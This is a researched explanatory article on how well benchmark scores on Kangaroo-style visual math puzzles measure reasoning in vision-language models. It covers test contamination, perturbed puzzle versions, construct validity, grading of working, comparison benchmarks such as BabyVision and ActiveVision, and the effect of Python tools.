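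Private test sets, such as the one behind *MathSight*, stay useful for longer. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't check the results and that the owners may give only some companies access. Private sets can also be expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert questions, needed a prize fund of $500,000 to attract contributions. Each test of a commercial model also makes the set a little less private, because the questions usually have to be sent to the developer's computers.

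Anyone who wants the Danish dataset's files must share their contact details and confirm that they won't use the items to train AI models. This should stop careful developers from training on the files by accident, but it can't stop someone who ignores the terms, and it doesn't cover copies of the original contest papers. The dataset's public description also includes one complete item, with its answer and solution.

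### Changing the puzzle

Another defence against prior exposure is to change a puzzle so that its answer changes. One item calls a three-digit number spectacular if its middle digit is greater than the sum of the other two, and asks for the longest run of consecutive spectacular numbers. The options are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The longest run is 190 to 197, so the answer is 8. If the rule is changed so that the middle digit must exceed the sum by at least 2, the run ends at 196 and the answer is 7. A model that understands the puzzle should solve both versions, but one that remembers the original answer may still choose 8.

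*DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to visual mathematics. The researchers wrote 501 programs that each produce many versions of a question by changing numbers, shapes, colours or graphs. Most of the questions are at high-school or university level, and 27 are based on MATH-Vision problems. The researchers gave models ten versions of each question and recorded both the accuracy over all 5,010 versions and the share of questions a model got right in all ten versions.

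| Model (2024) | All versions | All ten right | Puzzles, all versions | Puzzles, all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 35.3% | 44.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 26.9% | 20.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1% | 28.3% | 28.2% | 0.0% |

The puzzle results are the closest to Kangaroo, but they come from only 17 questions, so GPT-4o's 11.8% is two of them.

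The score for getting all ten versions of a question right is normally lower than the average score. If GPT-4o had a 63.7% chance of getting each version right, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only 1% of the time. If it always got either all ten right or all ten wrong, it would get all ten right 63.7% of the time. Its actual score was 34.7%, about midway between the two.

Zou and colleagues argue that random variation doesn't explain the drop, because models usually gave the same answer when asked the same question again. GPT-4o's replies matched its first one 94.1% of the time. But if the answer to each of ten versions has a 5.9% chance of changing, the chance that none changes is only 54% (0.941¹⁰). Noise could therefore account for a fair part of GPT-4o's drop, but not much of the drop for Qwen2-VL-72B, whose replies matched 98.9% of the time. For 21.8% of the questions,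 GPT-4o could solve some versions but failed others every time, which is stronger evidence that the drop isn't just noise.

Failing a changed version of a question doesn't prove that a model had memorised the original. Zou and colleagues found that, of the 171 questions Claude 3.5 Sonnet got wrong, it gave the same answer regardless of the changes in only 4.1%, or about seven. In one of these, it kept answering 2π for the period of a wave, whatever the graph showed. Misread figures caused a third of its errors. Another 19% were calculation mistakes, and randomly chosen numbers are often more awkward to work with than those picked for a contest. The students who provided the human score of 77.3% saw only two versions of each question, so nobody knows how often people would get all ten versions right.

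A model can also get a changed version of a question right for the wrong reason. *MatheMagic* (2025) generates text-only arithmetic questions with altered rules that the model has to work out from examples. In 19.8% of the questions, ordinary arithmetic still gives the right answer. Without examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 19.8% overall and zero with those questions removed. A program that generates new Kangaroo puzzles should likewise discard any version whose answer matches the original's.

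Park and colleagues tested whether altered pictures can reveal contamination that the researchers introduced themselves. They used an image generator to alter each picture so that a different option became correct, for example by changing the number on a speed-limit sign. People then removed any altered question without a clear answer. Before training on the test, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 62.0% on the original questions and 78.2% on the altered ones, which were evidently easier. After three passes through the test, it scored 99.0% on the originals but only 56.0% on the altered ones.

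That is a very clear signal, but three passes through the whole test is also very heavy exposure. The method flags a model only if it does worse on the altered questions. Because those questions are easier, a model with lighter contamination might still do better on them, just by less than it otherwise would, and so not be flagged. Image generators also handle text and complex geometry poorly, so drawing programs like those in *DynaMath* would be safer for Kangaroo diagrams.

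*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) takes 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and asks four new questions about each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hardest kind from the image, without seeing the original question. Six open models scored only 1% to 9% without the images, so the questions do require them. The paper attributes differences in scores between the kinds of question to how much each lets a model rely on remembered text. However, some of the new questions may simply be harder, and only 20 of the images concern visual mathematics.

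It would be fairly easy to test directly for contamination in Kangaroo scores. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, about a month after that year's contest, so its training data very probably didn't include the 2026 papers. Researchers could give it those papers and compare its score with its 2025 score, using children's results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. With 168 items from each year, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 5 points, so the test would detect only substantial contamination.

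## Does a high score show that a model can reason?

GPT-5.5 scored 94.9% on the 2025 Kangaroo papers. If it did as well on the 2026 papers, memorised answers would no longer be a likely explanation, but people could still disagree about which ability the score measures. That disagreement would be about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

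### From answers to reasoning

Anyone who concludes from a contest score that a model can reason makes three inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

| Inference | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| From these answers to skill at contest puzzles | Similar scores on new papers, well above chance, with sound working |
| From skill at contest puzzles to visual reasoning | Much lower scores without the pictures, and good scores on other visual tasks |
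| From visual reasoning to reasoning in general | Good scores on very different tasks, such as planning or finding the flaw in an argument |

Psychologists developed ways to check such inferences because they often test traits they can't observe directly, such as personality. A test's scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and much less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If models' Kangaroo scores correlated more with their scores for reading small print than with their scores on other visual puzzles, the contest would largely test how well they read small print. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

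Many papers that introduce benchmarks skip these checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
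| Compared the models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Even when a paper defined the term, its meaning was open to dispute in 47.8% of cases. The percentages are approximate because pairs of experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems, a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they want more clarity when people use it to draw conclusions about "logical reasoning". The Kangaroo benchmarks raise the same problem. SMART-840 has far better data on human performance than most benchmarks, but its items come from competition papers that the organisers wrote to challenge children, not to cover visual reasoning evenly. Bean and colleagues also warn that exams taken without a calculator use convenient numbers, so success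 on them doesn't predict success with awkward numbers.

### Right answers with wrong working

In the brochure puzzle, the 9 and the 5 show through the windows, so the answer is 14. A model that wrongly picked the 8 and the 6 would also answer 14. Someone would have to read its working to notice the mistake.

When Cherian and colleagues read GPT-4o's working on SMART-840, its score barely changed, from 42.4% to 42.5%. The results for each grade group make it doubtful that GPT-4o almost never reached a right answer by bad reasoning, although the overall scores seem to show this.

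| Grade group | Marked by a program | Marked by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| 3–4 | 38.6% | 36.7% |
| 5–6 | 35.1% | 36.0% |
| 7–8 | 47.1% | 46.7% |
| 9–10 | 41.3% | 43.3% |
| 11–12 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Rejecting right answers with poor working can only lower a score, yet three of the six scores went up when people did the marking. The markers may have recognised answers that the program had failed to extract. If they rejected 20 right answers and recovered 20 others, the total would stay the same. The two sets of scores may also describe different replies, because the program's scores are averages over about five runs, while the hand-marked ones seem to come from a single run. The marking standard was also lenient, since the working had to be reasonable but not necessarily correct.

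A model's working can look convincing even when it is wrong. In one puzzle for third-graders, four jigsaw pieces form a calculation when put together, and the child must give its result. Gemini-Pro's reply described arranging the pieces mentally, stated that they formed 18 + 6, and gave the answer 24. The arithmetic is correct and 24 is one of the options, but the answer is wrong.

Few researchers have graded the steps in visual puzzles. *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) describes VERIFY, a 2025 test by Liu and colleagues with 600 diagram puzzles and human-annotated reasoning steps. The best models got 21.7% of the answers right, and models often gave flawed reasoning for right answers. With a score this low, many of the right answers may be lucky guesses, so flawed reasoning is not surprising.

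Nobody appears to have published a similar study of the leading 2026 models on Kangaroo puzzles. A grader could check separately whether a reply reads the picture correctly and whether each step follows from the last. On the brochure puzzle, this would catch the model that added 8 and 6. These checks would not prove that a model used the steps it wrote down, but sound working on puzzle after puzzle would be strong evidence that it was not guessing.

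### Other simple visual tasks

If skill at contest puzzles is part of a general ability to reason about pictures, a model that is good at them should also do well on other simple visual tasks. Three benchmarks from 2026 provide a comparison: BabyVision (Chen and colleagues), the Visual Reasoning Benchmark (Huti and colleagues), and ActiveVision, from *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues).

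| Benchmark | Items | People | Best model in the paper, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 388 | 94.1% (16 adults) | Gemini 3 Pro, 49.7% |
| Visual Reasoning Benchmark | 701 | Three adults all agreed on 94% of the answers | Gemini 3 Flash, 78% |
| ActiveVision | 85 | 96.1% (three people) | GPT-5.5, 10.6% |

For BabyVision, Chen and colleagues started with about 100 sample pictures, based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, and searched the web for similar ones. They removed pictures with a lot of text and kept only questions that two experts agreed on. Besides the folding and block-counting puzzles, the questions include mazes, shadow matching and spot-the-difference puzzles.

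Scores varied widely even within one type of task. On questions about following lines and paths, adults averaged 94.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 43.4%. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.3% on one kind of line puzzle but 13.2% on another, in which the solver must work out which objects are connected. Each kind has few questions, but a gap this large suggests that "visual tracking" is not a single skill for the model.

The paper is best known for comparing models with young children. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points below six-year-olds, and most of the other models scored below the average three-year-old. This comparison used only 20 questions, so a 20-point gap is four questions. The children came from one school, with 20 in each of four age groups. The comparison with adults, which used all 388 questions, is much stronger evidence that the models of January 2026 were weak at these tasks.

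The Visual Reasoning Benchmark uses real exam questions for children near the end of primary school. The questions come from a Zambian test of non-verbal reasoning and the entrance test for a network of Indian government schools. Each question has four options, so random guessing would average 25%. The 45 models tested scored between 23% and 78%.

Huti and colleagues treat 94% as the minimum for classroom use. That figure is the share of questions on which all three adult markers gave the same answer, after the team removed 34 questions without a clear majority answer. With those included, it would be about 90%. More importantly, it isn't a score for pupils. In earlier research that the team cites, children aged 9 to 12 scored 73% to 81% on tasks about the features of objects and 55% to 72% on tasks that required moving shapes mentally. The tasks were different, but the results suggest that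 78% may be no worse than a typical pupil's score.

The models had a similar pattern of difficulty. After allowing for the model, the exam and the question format, Huti and colleagues found that accuracy was about 9 points lower on questions involving folding, 5.8 points lower on those involving reflection and 5 points lower on those involving rotation. It was about 5 points higher on questions about changes in size. So moving shapes seems to be harder than recognising their features, for both children and models.

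Huti and colleagues left flaws such as faded lines in the exam papers. Models averaged 38% accuracy on clean questions and about 30% on those with moderate flaws, and the best models' accuracy fell the most. The team suggests that these models rely on matching fine visual patterns. But a model already near 25% has little room to fall, so the steeper drop among the best models is weak evidence for that explanation.

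*Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (2026) describes KidGym, a set of reasoning tasks on two-dimensional grids. Its design draws mainly on the Wechsler preschool scale, an intelligence test for children from about two and a half to seven. The scale gives separate scores for verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, reasoning with new problems, working memory and processing speed. Psychologists checked the original tasks with children, which doesn't show that different tasks modelled on them measure the same abilities in AI models. The separate scores are still a useful precedent, because a single Kangaroo score is unlikely to be enough to describe a model's reasoning when psychologists don't rely on a single number to describe a four-year-old's intelligence.

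The gap between models and people was largest on ActiveVision. Its 17 task types include following a rope through a tangle, counting separate fields in an aerial view and finding shapes that match a template. A program draws random shapes and curves that are hard to describe in words, and an image generator makes the drawing look like a photograph. People took about half a minute per item.

In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 94.8% on MATH-Vision without tools, according to Kimi, but 3.5% on ActiveVision. GPT-5.5 scored 92.2% on MATH-Vision and 10.6% on ActiveVision. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, the cost per item rose almost a hundredfold, but its ActiveVision score rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%. In three tasks where models had to give the labels or regions along a path, no model ever got the whole path right, and most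 went wrong within the first two steps.

Zhang and colleagues designed the tasks to be difficult for models that describe a picture once and then reason from the description, so the result doesn't represent performance on ordinary visual tasks. Five items of each kind are also too few to rank the models. But the result shows that a model can score about 95% on competition diagrams and still be unable to follow a rope.

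### What tools change

Letting models run Python code raised their scores on MATH-Vision, and it can help much more on simpler visual puzzles. The *Kimi K2.6* model card on Hugging Face gives results with and without Python for five models from early 2026.

| Model | MATH-Vision | MATH-Vision with Python | BabyVision | BabyVision with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 96.1% | 49.7% | 80.2% |
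| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.8% | 95.7% | 51.6% | 68.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 87.4% | 93.2% | 39.8% | 68.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.2% | 85.0% | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.2% | 84.6% | 14.8% | 38.4% |

Without Python, the five models rank in almost the same order on both benchmarks, with only the top two swapped. This is some evidence of convergent validity, since a model that is better at competition diagrams also tends to be better at simple visual puzzles. But the scores on the two benchmarks are very different, so a high MATH-Vision score is a poor guide to how many simple visual puzzles a model can solve.

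On BabyVision, Kimi K2.6 scored only 3 points higher than Kimi K2.5 without Python, but 28 points higher with it. Most of the improvement was therefore in using code to examine pictures rather than in answering directly from them.

Tools also account for part of the rise in the best BabyVision scores during 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7% in January without tools, while Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% in July with Python, a difference of about 41 points. Python alone raised GPT-5.4's score by about 30 points. Without Python, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.6%, only about 2 points more than its predecessor. Kimi's July comparison gives BabyVision scores only with Python, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5 could also do well without it.

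To test the effect of tools, Zhang and colleagues gave each ActiveVision item to coding agents, which are models that can write and run programs over many steps. Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the items this way, GPT-5.5 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 24.7%. The agents did best at matching shapes, because a program can crop a template and measure how well it fits. On path-following tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 1 of 25 items and Fable 5 solved 10. None of the agents could count the loops in a tangle.

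The agents often failed because they didn't detect their programs' mistakes. In one maze, a program treated a shadowed hedge as part of a path and so wrongly connected two openings. The agent had an image with the false route marked on it and still accepted the result. Each item also took the agents 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63. Code should work better on contest drawings, which are usually much cleaner than these realistic images.

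Choosing a suitable program and checking its output takes reasoning, but it tests a different ability from solving the puzzle without tools. Swedish pupils may sketch during the contest but may not use scissors, because a child who could cut out the brochure and fold it would no longer have to imagine the fold. Enlarging part of a picture is like holding the paper closer and leaves the puzzle largely unchanged. But a model that uses a program to try every path through a maze has to write and check code instead of following a path by eye.

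### What the failures show

In 2024, Cherian and colleagues suggested that models may not reason as people do. The models scored higher on the competition papers for older children than on those for younger children, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models' success depended on similarity to their training data. They argued that human reasoning goes beyond similarity to examples a person has already seen.

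The grade pattern only weakly supports this argument, because much of it comes from the changing mix of puzzles, and Cherian and colleagues didn't measure how similar any puzzle was to the training data. Researchers could measure this similarity for an open model whose training data they can search. They could then compare the model's success on familiar and unfamiliar puzzles that children find equally hard, keeping image-text and text-only puzzles separate.

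There is better evidence that models have different strengths and weaknesses from children. On the papers for grades 1 and 2, GPT-4o had far more trouble with image-text items than with text-only ones, while the children did not. This shows that a model can have advanced skills without the simple ones that children usually learn first. It doesn't show that the model can't reason, because a mathematician with very poor eyesight might have similar results.

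The main alternative explanation is that models reason well but have trouble getting information from pictures. In an example from *ResVision*, a model counted three stripes on a shoe that had four. When the researchers enlarged the whole photograph, the model counted four, although the larger image contained no new information. A well-known brand of shoe has three stripes, so the model may have relied on what it had seen in training when the detail was unclear, in which case both explanations are partly right.

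Another *ResVision* experiment tested counting by placing between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip that the visual encoder represented with 10 tokens. A simple classifier could read the correct number from the encoder's output every time. The language model was right at least 93% of the time with fewer than 10 shapes, 27% of the time with 10, and never with more than 10. So the encoder had captured the information, but the language model couldn't use it. *ResVision* attributes this failure to the crowding of several shapes into one token. But a model that couldn't count past 10 would give the same results, so the experiment needs repeating with the shapes spread over a longer strip.

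Poor perception doesn't explain every failure. o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, failed most paper-folding problems even when it received the folds as text. But GPT-5.5 scored 97% on difficult olympiad-level problems without pictures, so a general inability to reason can't explain why it couldn't follow a rope. For the leading models of 2026, most failures on simple picture puzzles more likely come from difficulty extracting and using visual information.

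People solve these puzzles in different ways, which also makes it harder to draw conclusions from differences between models and children. Huti and colleagues argue that a right answer doesn't imply human-like reasoning, because people use mental images while models generate text based on the picture. But people don't always picture the paper in a folding puzzle, and a child who looks for a symmetrical pattern of holes instead is still reasoning.

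Models' rapid progress is another reason to doubt that they are fundamentally unable to reason about pictures. On the Visual Reasoning Benchmark, the top scores rose from the low 30s in late 2024 to 78% by January 2026, apparently without tools. But models may also have improved because developers trained them on similar tasks. Bean and colleagues warn that when a benchmark becomes popular, researchers develop methods that suit it unusually well. BabyVision now appears in developers' comparisons, and Chen and colleagues also collected 1,400 training examples of the same kinds. High scores on an unfamiliar test would be better evidence of a general ability, but the first scores on one such test, ActiveVision, were very low.

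Replacing pictures with exact descriptions can separate perception errors from reasoning errors, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning depends on familiarity. Researchers could test this by describing a new type of puzzle to a model in words. If the model failed it but solved familiar puzzles that needed as many steps, its skill would depend on familiarity. If it failed both, it would probably have trouble keeping track of the steps.

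### What an answer letter leaves out

A Kangaroo score doesn't show whether a model can explain a solution to a child. A tutor has to find the mistake in the child's working. For example, a child who answered 15 to the brochure puzzle forgot that the left flap also covers the bottom row. Huti and colleagues note that their benchmark doesn't test whether a model can give gradual hints or respond to a pupil's diagram.

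The contest also doesn't ask for drawings, although drawing a line through a maze is the most natural way to solve it. Chen and colleagues turned 280 BabyVision questions into a drawing test, in which image-generating models had to mark the solution on the picture. The best, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right. GPT-Image-1.5 got 9.8%, and neither solved any mazes. The results show that a model that can produce images can still have difficulty following a path. They don't show how well a vision-language model could draw with code, because the models tested are built to produce pictures.

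Contest puzzles also always contain enough information, unlike many real questions. *EA-Bench* (2026) tests models on instructions with missing, redundant or conflicting information. Researchers could change Kangaroo puzzles in similar ways. In the puzzle where Vera takes fruit from a table, no one could work out how many oranges remain without the total of twelve pieces. If it were left out, a good response would be to ask for it. If the total were changed to 13, there would be 7 oranges to halve, and a good response would be to point out that this doesn't give a whole number.

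The human markers for the Visual Reasoning Benchmark could refuse to answer a question that seemed to have no correct option, and their refusals helped the team remove faulty items. The models had to choose one of the four options. A "no answer" option would help, but a test would also need plenty of ordinary puzzles, because a model that always chose "no answer" would get every impossible puzzle right. GPT-5.5 did something similar on two ActiveVision tasks that involved finding differences between panels. At its three highest levels of reasoning effort, it never reported a false difference but missed every real one.
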